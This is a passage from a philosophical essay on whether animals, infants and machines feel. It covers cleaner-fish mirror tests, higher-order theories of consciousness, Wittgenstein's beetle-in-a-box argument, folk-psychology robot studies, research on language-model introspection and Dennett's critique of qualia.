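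De Waal thought the result fell short of self-recognition. He argued that scraping is a stereotyped action in many fish and that an injected mark might irritate the skin. Rhesus monkeys that fail the ordinary test will use a mirror to groom around an implant in their heads, apparently because they can feel the implant as well as see it. Gallup suggested to National Geographic that a wrasse might mistake its reflection for another fish and scrape its own throat to draw that fish's attention to a parasite.

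*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports new experiments designed to meet such objections. All 14 new fish in the standard test scraped their throats. The six that also received blue and green marks ignored those colours. When the experimenters injected a mark deeper, fish scraped with or without a mirror, so irritation does cause scraping, but the usual shallow mark does not seem to irritate them. Six experienced fish also saw another marked fish through clear glass, and none of the six scraped. This result counts against Gallup's suggestion, since a fish that scraped to signal to another fish should also have scraped when it saw a real neighbour.

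*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) reports more surprising experiments with photographs. Ten wrasse saw pictures of themselves and of strangers. Before they had used a mirror, they attacked both. After using one, they attacked strangers' pictures about 20 times in five minutes and their own only once or twice. They also spared a picture with their own face on a stranger's body, but not one with a stranger's face on their own body. A photograph doesn't move with the viewer, so the fish could not have been matching movements. When eight fish saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat, six scraped their own throats, though three of them did so only once an hour. None scraped their throats when they saw a marked picture of a familiar fish.

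The researchers have drawn bolder conclusions over time. In 2019 they denied that passing the test showed the fish to be self-aware. By 2023 they credited the fish with a mental image of their own faces and a capacity for "private self-awareness", which involves mental states as well as the visible body. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) also credited them with a mental image of their whole bodies. For *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours, and the researchers argued that such fast recognition requires an existing sense of self.

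That argument is weaker than it looks. In the 2022 study, five of nine fish new to mirrors had also scraped, and Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to cite this against them, because Gallup's inexperienced chimpanzees had ignored their marks. The same kind of result is now cited as evidence of quick self-recognition. A fast response might mean that the fish already had a self-concept, or that the response does not require one. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, find the evidence for self-recognition convincing only in humans and some great apes.

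Even on the boldest reading, the wrasse has a picture of its face and recognizes the picture as itself. This may be impressive cognition, but a phone that unlocks for its owner also stores a picture of a face. Whether the wrasse feels anything when it scrapes is a separate question, unless some argument connects feeling with self-awareness.

### The argument that feeling needs self-monitoring

Rosenthal's higher-order theory supplies such an argument. A higher-order thought is a thought about one's own mental state, such as the thought that one is in pain. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

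1. A mental state is conscious only if its owner is aware of being in it.
2. To be aware of being in a state in this way, one must have a thought to the effect that one is in it.
3. There is something it is like to be in a state only if the state is conscious.
4. So there is something it is like to be in pain only for a creature that has a thought to the effect that it is in pain.

Subliminal perception supports the first premise, because we say that a person did not consciously see a word if she was in no way aware of seeing it. Rosenthal supports the second by arguing that the alternative, an inner sense that perceives our mental states, would have sensory qualities of its own, and we find none. The thought must also seem direct to its owner, because someone who works out from a friend's remarks that she herself must be angry does not feel the anger just by working it out. The thought need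 not itself be conscious. If it had to be, it would need a further conscious thought about it, and so on without end.

Rosenthal also thinks that higher-order thoughts determine what experiences are like. As Shani explains the argument, people who learn new concepts for the tastes of wine come to notice finer differences in their own sensations, and with fewer concepts their experience would be cruder. Rosenthal concludes that without any higher-order thoughts, the sensation would not be like anything at all. Shani objects that a wine expert refines experience that was already there, which does not show that higher-order thoughts create experience.

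The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Block would say that the argument changes the meaning of "conscious" between the first premise, where it means that the owner monitors the state, and the third, where it means that the state is felt. Rosenthal replies that these are the same thing, because what a state is like for someone is just how it appears to her, and a state can't appear to her if she is wholly unaware of it. His opponents agree that a pain nobody notices sounds odd, but they deny that noticing it takes a second mental state.

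In *Brute Experience* (1989), Peter Carruthers used a related theory to argue against conscious experience in animals. He began with a driver who steers round obstacles while thinking hard about something else. The driver must have seen the obstacles, since he avoided them, but Carruthers held that there was nothing it was like for him to see them. He proposed that all animal experience is like this, including pain. In the form he later gave it, the argument has three premises:

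1. An experience is phenomenally conscious only if it is available for its owner to think about as an experience.
2. Thinking about experiences in this way requires a concept of experience, which belongs to a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others.
3. Few if any other animals have a theory of mind.

Carruthers concluded that few if any other animals are phenomenally conscious. For an experience to be conscious, he required only that it be *available* to higher-order thought, whereas Rosenthal requires an actual higher-order thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that phenomenal consciousness depends on self-reflective thought as strong and highly doubted. Carruthers has since come to think that the question of whether an animal is phenomenally conscious often has no answer.

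The driver is weak evidence for the first premise, because he may have experienced the road faintly and forgotten it within seconds. It is also much harder to imagine someone driving for ten minutes with a badly burnt hand and feeling nothing because his mind is elsewhere. When that does happen, as with some soldiers wounded in battle, we tend to say that the wound did not hurt, rather than that it hurt without the soldier knowing.

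### Babies and other animals

The obvious objection is that babies feel pain. About 65% of children pass the mirror test by 18 months, and they take longer to understand that people can have false beliefs. If feeling required the self-awareness measured by the mirror test or by false-belief tests, a one-year-old who touched a hot stove would cry and pull her hand away but feel nothing. Most people are far more confident that she feels pain than they are of any premise in Rosenthal's or Carruthers's argument, so they will reject a premise rather than accept the conclusion.

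Higher-order theorists can accept the conclusion and try to explain away the confidence. They can say that the child is in a state that does much of what pain does in adults, and that adults who see her cry naturally imagine the feeling as well. The confidence does come partly from sympathy with behaviour, which is why people also wince when someone kicks a robot dog. But it also rests on the fact that the child has a human nervous system that is already sending signals from the burn to the brain. Carruthers was at least willing to consider that young children might be in the same position as animals.

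Rosenthal instead makes the required thoughts simpler. A baby needs only a thought like "this hurts", not a theory of minds, and many animals might have such thoughts too. On this view babies can feel pain, but the theory becomes harder to apply to other cases. If the thought requires no language, no concept of belief and no ability to recognise oneself, it is hard to say what would show that a crab lacks it. David Armstrong and William Lycan, among others, replace the thought with an inner scanning of one's own states, which requires fewer concepts but raises the same difficulty.

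Shani adds that the ability to feel is surely much older in evolution than conceptual thought, so a theory that makes feeling depend on concepts gets their order backwards. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because a higher-order theorist will agree that *sensing* is old but reply that whether early animals felt what they sensed is the question in dispute.

Animals also show that one kind of self-awareness can occur without another. Rhesus monkeys fail Gallup's mirror test, yet Hampton's monkeys seemed to know when they had forgotten a picture. The wrasse passes a version of the test, but no one has shown that it monitors its own memory. If passing indicated the theory of mind that Carruthers required for feeling, as Gallup's reasoning suggests, a wrasse would be more likely to feel pain than a rhesus monkey. Hardly anyone would accept this, and a higher-order theorist doesn't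 have to, because the theory concerns thoughts about sensations rather than recognition of a face in a mirror.

### When the higher-order thought is wrong

Some critics doubt that a higher-order thought could produce feeling. Shani, following Alvin Goldman, asks how a mental state could come to be felt merely because another state represents it. Thinking about the Eiffel Tower doesn't change the tower. Rosenthal can reply that a state does not have to change to become conscious. A singer becomes famous when enough people hear of her, even if nothing in her changes, and a pain might similarly become conscious through its relation to a higher-order thought. This reply works if feeling is like fame. Critics think that feeling belongs to the pain itself, so for them the comparison assumes what Rosenthal needs to show.

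A harder problem is that thoughts can be mistaken. Rosenthal himself describes dental patients who insist that the drill hurts although the nerve is numb. Once the dentist explains that they are mistaking fear and vibration for pain, the drilling stops seeming painful. On Rosenthal's theory, these patients had a thought that they were in pain when they were actually in a different state. There might even be cases in which the thought occurs without any state for it to be about.

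If what the patient feels matches the lower state, the fear and vibration, then the higher-order thought does not determine what the experience is like and cannot explain why she says that it hurts. If what she feels matches the thought instead, she feels pain without having a pain state, and the lower state seems never to have been needed. Rosenthal takes this second option. He holds that consciousness concerns how one's mental life appears, and that life can appear to include a pain that isn't there, just as a person can see a dagger that isn't there.

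Block (2011) replied that this gives up the theory's original attraction. The theory began with the idea that a conscious state is one that its owner is aware of, but in the empty case there is no such state. He also argued that if an unconscious thought about a pain that does not exist can be as bad for someone as real agony, we need to know why that thought hurts when so many other thoughts about pain do not. A person who calmly believes that she will be in pain tomorrow does not feel it now. Rosenthal can reply that the thoughts in his theory must be about the present and seem direct, but these differences do not obviously explain why such a thought hurts.

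The self-representational theory is meant to avoid the gap by making the awareness part of the experience. On this view, which goes back to Franz Brentano, an experience of a red apple represents the apple and also, in the background, itself. The awareness then can't occur without a state to be aware of, though the state might still misrepresent itself. Greg Janzen thinks that this implicit self-awareness fully explains the felt character of perception. Uriah Kriegel, who developed the theory in more detail, has conceded that a materialist reduction of phenomenal consciousness remains elusive. Babies and animals could also meet this theory's requirements much more easily, because it requires no separate thought about the experience.

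### Feeling with little sense of self

Some children have hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral cortex should be. In *Consciousness Without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described a week he spent with five such children and their families. The children smiled and laughed, fussed when something upset them, and responded differently to familiar people and favourite toys or tunes than to others. Merker argued that the brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex.

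If he is right, this is a serious difficulty for higher-order theories, which usually place the monitoring in the front part of the cortex. A defender can say that the children's smiles are unfelt responses, or that the brainstem does the monitoring. Many of these children also keep some cortex, though much of it may not work. Their behaviour is flexible enough to make the first reply harder to accept, but it does not prove that they feel, because the same question arises about them as about the crab. Merker does not deny them every kind of self-awareness. He thinks the brainstem combines information about the body, its needs and its surroundings, which is close to awareness of one's body.

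Adults who take high doses of drugs such as psilocybin, LSD or 5-MeO-DMT sometimes report that the self disappeared while experience went on. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who has examined many of these reports, argues that they describe several different losses. Some people stop thinking about their life story, while others lose the sense of where their body ends. In the most extreme reports, nothing remains that the user would call a self. If those reports are accurate, they count even against Zahavi's view, because they describe experience without the minimal "for me" quality.

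These reports are hard to interpret because people give them afterwards. A drug that disrupts the sense of self may also disrupt memory, and someone who says "I had an experience in which there was no me" still claims the experience as her own. Zahavi's defenders can suggest that she lost thoughts about herself and the feeling of her body, but not the slight quality that nobody ordinarily notices. Higher-order theorists can make a similar reply to Shani, who points out that meditators who report an end to all thought describe their experience as intense rather than blank. On Rosenthal's theory, higher-order thoughts are mostly unconscious, so a meditator would not notice whether they had stopped. This protects the theory from the reports, but it also means that introspection cannot support it.

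### Machines that report on themselves

Self-monitoring without feeling is easier to find, at least when the monitoring is simple. A laptop tracks its battery and temperature and warns its user when either becomes a problem. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body by moving and recording the results. After losing part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new way to walk, but few people think it felt the damage.

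Language models are a less obvious case because they talk about themselves in human terms learned from human writing. Several recent studies test whether any of this talk depends on what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey injected a pattern associated with a particular concept into a model's internal activity, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model named the concept. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model given the pattern for text in capital letters reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The wording of the prompt greatly affects the results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an earlier injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the question was plain. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to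 its earlier states, detection rose to 39.9%, with very few extra false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) located internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it places it. Other results are negative. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

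These experiments bear on self-monitoring because the experimenter changes the model's internal state directly and its report changes too, which is hard to explain as mere imitation of how people talk. Lindsey warns that the setting is unnatural, so the ability may not be at work in ordinary conversation. Concluding that the model feels anything requires a further premise. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that correctly inferred its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is. The paper counts this as a minimal case of introspection and presumes that no conscious experience went with it. Someone who accepts Rosenthal's theory would need an argument for that presumption, because on that theory the right kind of self-monitoring makes a state conscious. But the theory explains how a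 *sensation* comes to be felt, and an injected concept or a temperature setting is not obviously a sensation. Before concluding that a model feels pain, a follower of Rosenthal would still have to find something in it that could count as an unconscious pain.

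## The argument from ordinary use: words for feeling have public criteria

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought we misrepresent how the word "pain" works when we assume that it names something inside a creature and that behaviour is at best a clue to it. People usually make this assumption when they look for pain in a crab, a baby or a language model. Later philosophers have drawn on his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) to argue that the question "But does it really feel anything?" can lose its meaning, much as "offside" has no meaning in tennis.

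### The beetle in the box

In section 293, Wittgenstein asks the reader to imagine that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is from looking into their own. People might have different things in their boxes, and some boxes might be empty, but this would make no difference to how they talk to one another about beetles. If the word has a use in their language, it can't be as the name of the thing in the box.

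The beetle stands for a sensation, viewed as something only its owner can observe. Wittgenstein thinks we learn the word "pain" from other people, not by looking inward and attaching a label. When a child falls over and cries, adults who see the grazed knee teach her to say that it hurts. In section 257, he imagines people who show no outward signs of pain. Nobody could teach their children the word "toothache". Perhaps a very clever child could invent a name for the sensation, but Wittgenstein asks what she would have done in naming it. The next time she used the name, she could not tell whether she was using it correctly or only thought she was. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* connects the passage with the idea of a "private language", whose words would refer to what only the speaker could know.

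One can reconstruct the argument in six premises:

1. A word has a meaning in a shared language only if speakers can teach it and correct one another's use of it.
2. Speakers teach and correct "pain" by public criteria, such as crying out, flinching and nursing a wound.
3. An inner item that only its owner could observe might differ between people, or be missing in some, without any change in how people use the word.
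4. Whatever could differ or be missing without any change in the use of a word is no part of its meaning.
5. So a private inner item is no part of the meaning of "pain".
6. Someone who asks whether a creature is in pain, and counts every public criterion as irrelevant, is asking about such an item.

It follows that this person has not asked a question about pain at all.

The conclusion does not make pain unreal. Wittgenstein writes that a sensation "is not a something, but not a nothing either". He rejects the idea that "pain" works like "beetle", as a label for an object that happens to be hidden. He also doesn't think we are usually unsure about other people's feelings, and he challenges the reader to try to doubt someone's fear or pain in a real case.

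On this argument, it still makes sense to ask about animals. According to section 281, one can say that something has sensations, sees or is conscious only of "a living human being and what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". The crab's readiness to leave its shell after a shock is the kind of behaviour that gives words for sensation a use. Wittgenstein remarks elsewhere that it is hard to imagine a stone having sensations, but when we look at a wriggling fly, pain seems to get a foothold at once. *'Only of a Living Human Being'* (2021), an essay on section 281, begins with a giant squid on television whose response to a threat immediately struck the writer as fear. On Wittgenstein's view, the mistake is to take in everything the squid or the crab does and still ask whether the feeling is there as well.

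### Hacker on "what it is like"

The Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker, one of Wittgenstein's main interpreters, applied this approach to Nagel's definition of consciousness. In *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* (2002), he argues that the phrase "there is something it is like" mixes up two ordinary ways of speaking.

The question "What is it like?" can ask for a comparison. If skiing resembles skating, there is something that skiing is like, namely skating. The question can also ask about a person's attitude. A veteran asked what it was like to fight in the war may answer that it was terrifying, but not that it was *like* terrifying. The word "like" appears in the question but not in the answer, so all that follows is that there was something the war *was* for him. Nagel says that he does not mean a comparison. Hacker thinks this leaves only the attitude, and that people have no attitude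 to most of what they experience. Someone walking down a street sees a lamp post and then a postbox. These are different experiences because she sees different things, and neither need feel any particular way. The smells of roses and lilac differ too, yet a person may find them equally delightful.

Hacker has another objection to asking what it is like for a bat to be a bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, because men are soldiers too and she could have had another job. But only a bat can be a bat, and a bat can't be anything else, so the words "for a bat" add nothing. At most, the question is about what bats' lives are like, and someone who knows enough about bats can answer it.

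Chalmers asks why seeing red is like *this* rather than like *that*. Hacker replies that a speaker who says "this" must be pointing to something. If she points to a red sample, then seeing red *is* seeing this colour, not something like seeing it. If she tries to point inward at her own experience, she might as well say "This is this".

The grammatical points are weaker than Hacker thinks. Nagel explained his phrase as meaning how things are for the subject, and people understand many idioms that make no sense word by word. The lamp post example is better, because it challenges the claim that every experience has its own felt quality. But it works only if a "feel" has to be a liking or a dislike. A person who sees the post differs from a blindsight patient who correctly guesses that it is there, even if both are indifferent to lamp posts. Hacker can say that the only difference is that the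 first person sees the post, but his opponents will reply that this difference is what they were talking about.

Hacker also makes an exception for pain. Pains are by definition disagreeable, so he allows that one can say, clumsily, that there is a way it feels to have one. His objection therefore applies to phenomenal consciousness in general but largely not to sentience. Many philosophers would first ask whether the crab has any experiences and only then whether some of them are unpleasant. If Hacker is right, we can skip the first question and investigate whether the crab finds shocks disagreeable by looking at what it does.

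### Harnad's repair

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that Nagel chose the wrong words but thinks better ones are easy to find. He argues in *The Senses of Sentience* that Nagel should have asked what it *feels* like to be a bat. He tests this wording by asking the same question about a baseball bat. It feels like something to be the animal, he says, but like nothing to be a baseball bat.

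For the same reason, Harnad, in *Pondering "consciousness"*, calls "consciousness" a weasel-word and "sentience" a clear one. He uses "sentience" in the broad sense, for the capacity to feel anything at all, including neutral feelings such as mild warmth. He has a point about "consciousness". Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, quote a dictionary that gives eight senses of "conscious", among them "deliberate". SelfAwarePatterns' *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* (2023) reports the philosopher Kevin Reuter's argument that "consciousness" is hardly an everyday word and that people who use it usually mean being awake. But "sentience" is clear only because Harnad has defined it using the ordinary word "feel". Other writers apply it to mere sensing or to intelligence.

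Harnad uses this word to separate the hard problem from the problem of other minds, which is that only the creature that feels can observe its feeling. He thinks we can usually overcome this problem by inference, and that we know dogs feel and rocks don't, but the hard problem remains. *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (National Humanities Center, 2011) considers a hand in a fire. A mechanism could detect the injury, pull the hand away, avoid fires in future and even say the right things about them, so it is hard to see what feeling adds. He regards feeling as a biological trait, like flying, but one for which nobody has found a causal role.

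This improves Nagel's wording but does not answer Wittgenstein. His beetle stood for a feeling that only its owner can observe, and changing the verb does not affect that. To answer him, Harnad would have to reject one of the premises. He could say, for instance, that adults use a child's crying to teach her the word, but that the word she learns names the feeling.

Hacker also rejects the phrase "feels like" for most experiences. He says that if we asked someone how it feels to see a table, she would wonder what we meant. Harnad would answer that seeing the table is felt, but neutrally. They agree that pain feels bad but disagree about neutral experience, where ordinary speech gives little guidance.

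### What people say about a robot

Philosophers often claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone who has it. If so, people without philosophical training should classify mental states roughly as philosophers do, grouping seeing red with feeling pain. Sytsma and Machery tested this in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010), using a robot called Jimmy, which had a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms.

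*Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) describes the design of Sytsma and Machery's study. In one story, either a robot called Jimmy or a human had to find the red box among boxes of several colours and put it in front of a door, and succeeded. In the other, the red box gave the agent an electric shock, and the agent did not try to move it again. Participants then rated whether the agent saw red, or whether it felt pain, from 1 ("Clearly no") to 7 ("Clearly yes"). Philosophers tended to deny that the robot did either, while non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but felt no pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

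The pattern has held up well. A project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, including this one, again found that non-philosophers were readier than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the study across cultures and also asked whether the robot "experienced" red or pain, in case "see" and "feel" were misleading, and the answers followed the same pattern. Brian Talbot had objected that people were answering too quickly. Sytsma and Machery used a barely legible printout to make people think harder, and a majority still said that the robot saw the colour.

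A more difficult objection is that "see" is ambiguous. Someone who says that Jimmy saw red may mean only that its camera detected the colour. To test this, Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols let people choose as many descriptions as they agreed with from a list that included "detected green", "saw green" and "identified the green box". Only 7 out of 25 people (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green", compared with 16 out of 28 (57%) for a human called Timmy. Sytsma points out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that only half the participants agreed that Timmy had *detected* green, although he had just picked out the green box. He suspected that the list was putting people off, and ran four more studies. In the first, which changed the colour but kept the form of the list, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", just over half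 agreed. When he also reordered the list and removed "detected", a clear majority agreed.

These studies show that many people will say a robot sees, but not what they mean by it. A participant who took "saw" to mean "detected with a camera" could have chosen it along with "identified" and "located". Sytsma himself thinks people treat "see" and "detect" as near-synonyms here. He can reply that they may have no richer sense in mind even for humans, but choices from a list don't establish that either.

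Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people were sorting states by valence, since pain is unpleasant and seeing red is not. Sytsma later preferred a simpler explanation, that people think of colours as being in objects and pains as being in injured parts of the body. They therefore think there is red in the box for Jimmy to see, but no pain in its metal arm to feel. Neither explanation requires people to have a concept of phenomenal consciousness.

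Wyrwa doubts that the studies can show whether people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers also count sounds, smells, moods and mental images as phenomenal, so two examples are a small sample. A better test would cover the whole range and include mental states that philosophers do not count as phenomenal. Explaining the idea to participants first would not help, because the study would then measure what they had just learned. He makes this objection to Peressini's *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), which found that people do recognise something like felt qualities but think of them as physical. Some evidence also suggests that people sense a puzzle. *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* cites experiments by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo in which people were less inclined to think that science could fully explain a phenomenon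 if they thought it involved subjective experience.

The results are mixed for Wittgenstein's followers. They support Hacker if ordinary people see no quality common to spotting a box and being in pain. But the crab and Jimmy both changed what they did after a shock, and people denied that Jimmy felt pain. Giving the robot a face with changing expressions made no difference. Scientific American describes a study by Bryce Huebner about a robot that acted exactly like a human. People would say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. If ordinary use decides what "pain" and "happy" mean, behaving like a human is not enough for either word to apply. However, Wittgenstein did write "living", and these participants may have thought that only living things can feel.

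### Pain without behaviour, and behaviour without pain

Analytic behaviourism is the view that "She is in pain" just means that she behaves, or is disposed to behave, in certain ways. Critics often accuse Wittgenstein of holding this view. Actors are a problem for it, because a good actor can scream and clutch his leg without being in pain. They are not a problem for Wittgenstein's idea of a criterion, which normally justifies us in applying a word but can mislead us in a particular case. We find out that the man was acting by getting more public evidence, such as seeing him laugh backstage. Behaviourism is also a poor account of what people say about themselves, since a person with toothache does not look in a mirror to find out whether she is in pain. Wittgenstein suggests that "It hurts" takes the place of a cry, so it isn't a report on behaviour.

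In the 1960s Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-Spartans", who feel pain as we do and can talk about it, but have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or otherwise show it. He then imagined people who have stopped even talking about their pain. If such people could be in pain, then pain is neither behaviour nor a disposition to behave.

The example refutes behaviourism but does not directly refute Wittgenstein, who held that such people could not teach a child the word "toothache". We can use the word to describe them because we learned it among people who cry and complain. But this is a problem for the sixth premise. If we can apply "pain" to people who meet none of the usual criteria, then a person who sets the criteria aside may still be asking a meaningful question. A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that we understand the super-Spartans as humans who are holding something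 back. We know what their training suppressed, but we do not know what a silent crab would be holding back.

Zombies raise the opposite problem, because they behave like us but feel nothing. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel allowed that robots of this kind might be impossible, but thought nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. A Wittgensteinian will ask what it would mean to suppose that a friend screaming with a broken leg is a zombie. Nagel's defenders will say that they understand the supposition from their own case, since they know what would be missing. Wittgenstein would reply that they are pointing inward again. I think neither side can persuade the other without an independent argument about what gives a word its meaning.

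The fourth premise is more vulnerable. Before modern chemistry, people recognised gold by its colour, weight and softness. Suppose that some of what a town called gold was a different metal, and that nobody could yet tell the two apart. The townspeople would have used the word in the same way, but they would still have been wrong about some of their rings. Whether a word applies can depend on a hidden nature that its users know nothing about. A posteriori physicalists can likewise accept that we learn the word "pain" by public criteria and add that it picks out whatever state is usually responsible for them. This reply saves the question about the crab only if investigators could find the hidden nature, as chemists found what gold is. It doesn't help someone who means an item that no investigation could reach.

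Wittgenstein may be right about people, but the ordinary use of words for feeling developed around humans and the animals they lived with. Saying that a creature must resemble a living human being does not specify how closely, or in which ways. A crab, for example, guards its wounds but cannot grimace. Discoveries have sometimes guided speakers in extending other words. People once applied "hear" only to creatures that responded to sounds humans could also hear, and later learned that bats hear much higher ones. Nobody had to stipulate that this counted as hearing, because enough was known about ears and sound. With "pain", it is less clear what should guide us in extending the word.

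### Is the question about machines only practical?

Some recent writers think there is no hidden fact about whether a machine is conscious. Tiuninas (2025), in *The Hard Problems of AI*, traces the question to what he calls the private arena. I have a pain in my knee that nobody else can observe, so I picture it in a space that only I can see into. I then imagine that everyone else has such a space, and whether a machine's space has anything in it starts to seem like a hidden fact. Tiuninas thinks we actually start by treating others as conscious, because this helps us explain and predict what they do, and only afterwards picture something inside them.

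That still leaves the question of whether it is correct to call a machine conscious. Tiuninas borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. A submarine propels itself, as swimmers do, but has no intention of going anywhere. Deciding to call this swimming would teach us nothing about submarines. Tiuninas concludes that the only sensible question is how it is most useful to think of AI systems. He expects that as they improve, treating them as conscious will become so convenient that people will stop asking whether it is correct.

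His argument goes beyond Wittgenstein's. He writes that for another person to be in pain is "nothing more" than for them to act in ways that lead people to attribute pain to them. This is behaviourism, and it implies that an actor who pretends convincingly to be in pain really is in pain. He also says that we would talk just as we do now if everyone else were a zombie. This may show that our talk does not depend on hidden feelings, but it hardly shows that the idea of hidden feelings is empty, since the zombie example relies on that idea.

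Answering the practical question also seems to require answering the one it was meant to replace. Tiuninas suggests that we might define consciousness in whatever way leads to the most beneficial decisions about particular systems. But to add up the benefits, we would need to know who can benefit. A system that can suffer has interests of its own, and whether a system has such interests does not depend on what is convenient for its users.

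Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, finds a different fault in the question. Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher at Oxford, described a visitor who saw the colleges and libraries and then asked where the University was, as if it were one more building. Khadangi thinks people make a similar mistake when they say that "the AI" is afraid of being shut down. Behind the chat window there may be a trained model, stored memories, search tools and several copies running at once, and nobody has said which of these is supposed to be afraid. People could correct this by asking about a particular physical process instead, and Khadangi proposes a way to pick one out.

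Khadangi also warns that a model's first-person sentences come from human writing, and that readers understand them by drawing on their own experience. On Wittgenstein's account, a child's "It hurts" grows out of crying and is surrounded by other behaviour. A language model learned the sentence from text, so its words lack much of what makes the child's words a criterion of pain. This gives us reason to doubt that the model is in pain, but it doesn't make the question meaningless.

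In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) provide a reply to Tiuninas that also starts from ordinary practice. They think our habit of explaining behaviour by mental states gives us some justification for saying that a language model believes or wants something, unless we find a reason to think otherwise. On their view, beliefs and desires may require little more than the right pattern of behaviour, but phenomenal consciousness requires more, so they urge more caution about it. Huebner's participants treated the human-like robot in a similar way. A Wittgensteinian will ask what this further requirement is, if it isn't a private object like the beetle in the box.

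Most researchers who assess machines do not try to answer that. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, ask instead which features of a system's organisation go with experience, and whether what matters is behaviour, computation or something closer to biology. They exclude views on which there is no such connection to discover, but say this is a choice of method, not a refutation. In their illustrations, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the starting assumptions. They hope evidence can narrow such disagreements. Someone persuaded by the beetle argument would expect the gap to remain, because the two sides have not agreed on what would count as finding a feeling.

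## The claim that felt qualities are an illusion

Someone who has heard everything about the crab's behaviour and still wants to know whether it feels the shock must think that feeling is more than the crab's sensitivity to shocks. Illusionists agree that feeling seems to be something more, but they think this appearance is false, in humans as well as in crabs.

### Sensitivity plus something

Photographic film is sensitive to light, litmus paper to acid, and a fuel gauge to the level of petrol, but nobody thinks they feel anything. Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, observes that most people also think of plants and jellyfish as sensitive but not sentient, and credit "higher" animals with something extra. He uses "sentience" in the broad sense, for the lowest grade of consciousness. He writes that everybody agrees sentience requires sensitivity plus some further factor *x*, but that people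 seldom ask what *x* is and nobody has properly answered. He warns against assuming that the question is a good one.

Speed is one candidate for *x*, since plants respond to light and water much as animals do, only far more slowly. Dennett asks why making a process faster should at some point turn it into a mind. A brain has to be fast to deal with fast things such as stones and predators, but that doesn't explain why speed would add feeling. Another candidate is the material, which Dennett grants can matter because only some materials carry signals quickly enough. Otherwise he leans towards functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what it does. An artificial heart is a heart if it pumps blood, and he sees no obvious reason why minds should be different.

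Dennett advises studying the varieties of sensitivity one by one and looking for a crucial addition that would make it sentience. If none is found, he thinks the idea of sentience as a special category may "evaporate". Biologists have already done much of this study with crabs. Each finding reveals a more elaborate kind of sensitivity, but people can still ask whether the crab feels anything.

This does not show that there is no *x*. People knew that some diseases were contagious long before anyone could say what passed from one person to another. To make his case, Dennett needs to show that nothing real fits what philosophers say about the extra factor. He had tried to do so eight years earlier with a story about coffee.

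### Two coffee tasters

Philosophers often call felt qualities "qualia". Examples are the way a glass of milk looks to you at sunset and the way it tastes. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, lists four features that philosophers have traditionally attributed to qualia. They are ineffable, because no description conveys them to someone who has not had them. They are intrinsic, meaning that they belong to the experience itself, apart from its causes and effects. They are private, because no outside test can detect them. Finally, the person who has them knows them directly, without inference.

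Dennett imagines two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to make sure the flavour never changes. Both loved the coffee when they started, but neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes just as it did six years ago, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste, but the coffee tastes different to him now because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the nerves behind them.

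If they are right, Chase has the same quale as before but reacts to it differently, while Sanborn has a new quale and the same standards. But either could be wrong. Chase's quale may have changed too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may misremember the old taste, much as adults who revisit their first classroom are surprised at how small the desks are. For each man, the quale and the standards may also both have changed a little.

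Tests could help with the extreme cases. If Chase cannot match two sips of the same coffee a few minutes apart, there is little reason to trust his comparison across six years. Damage near Sanborn's taste buds would support his story. But what the men say and do depends both on how the coffee tastes to them and on how they react to the taste. When the changes are small, we cannot tell from their behaviour how much each has contributed.

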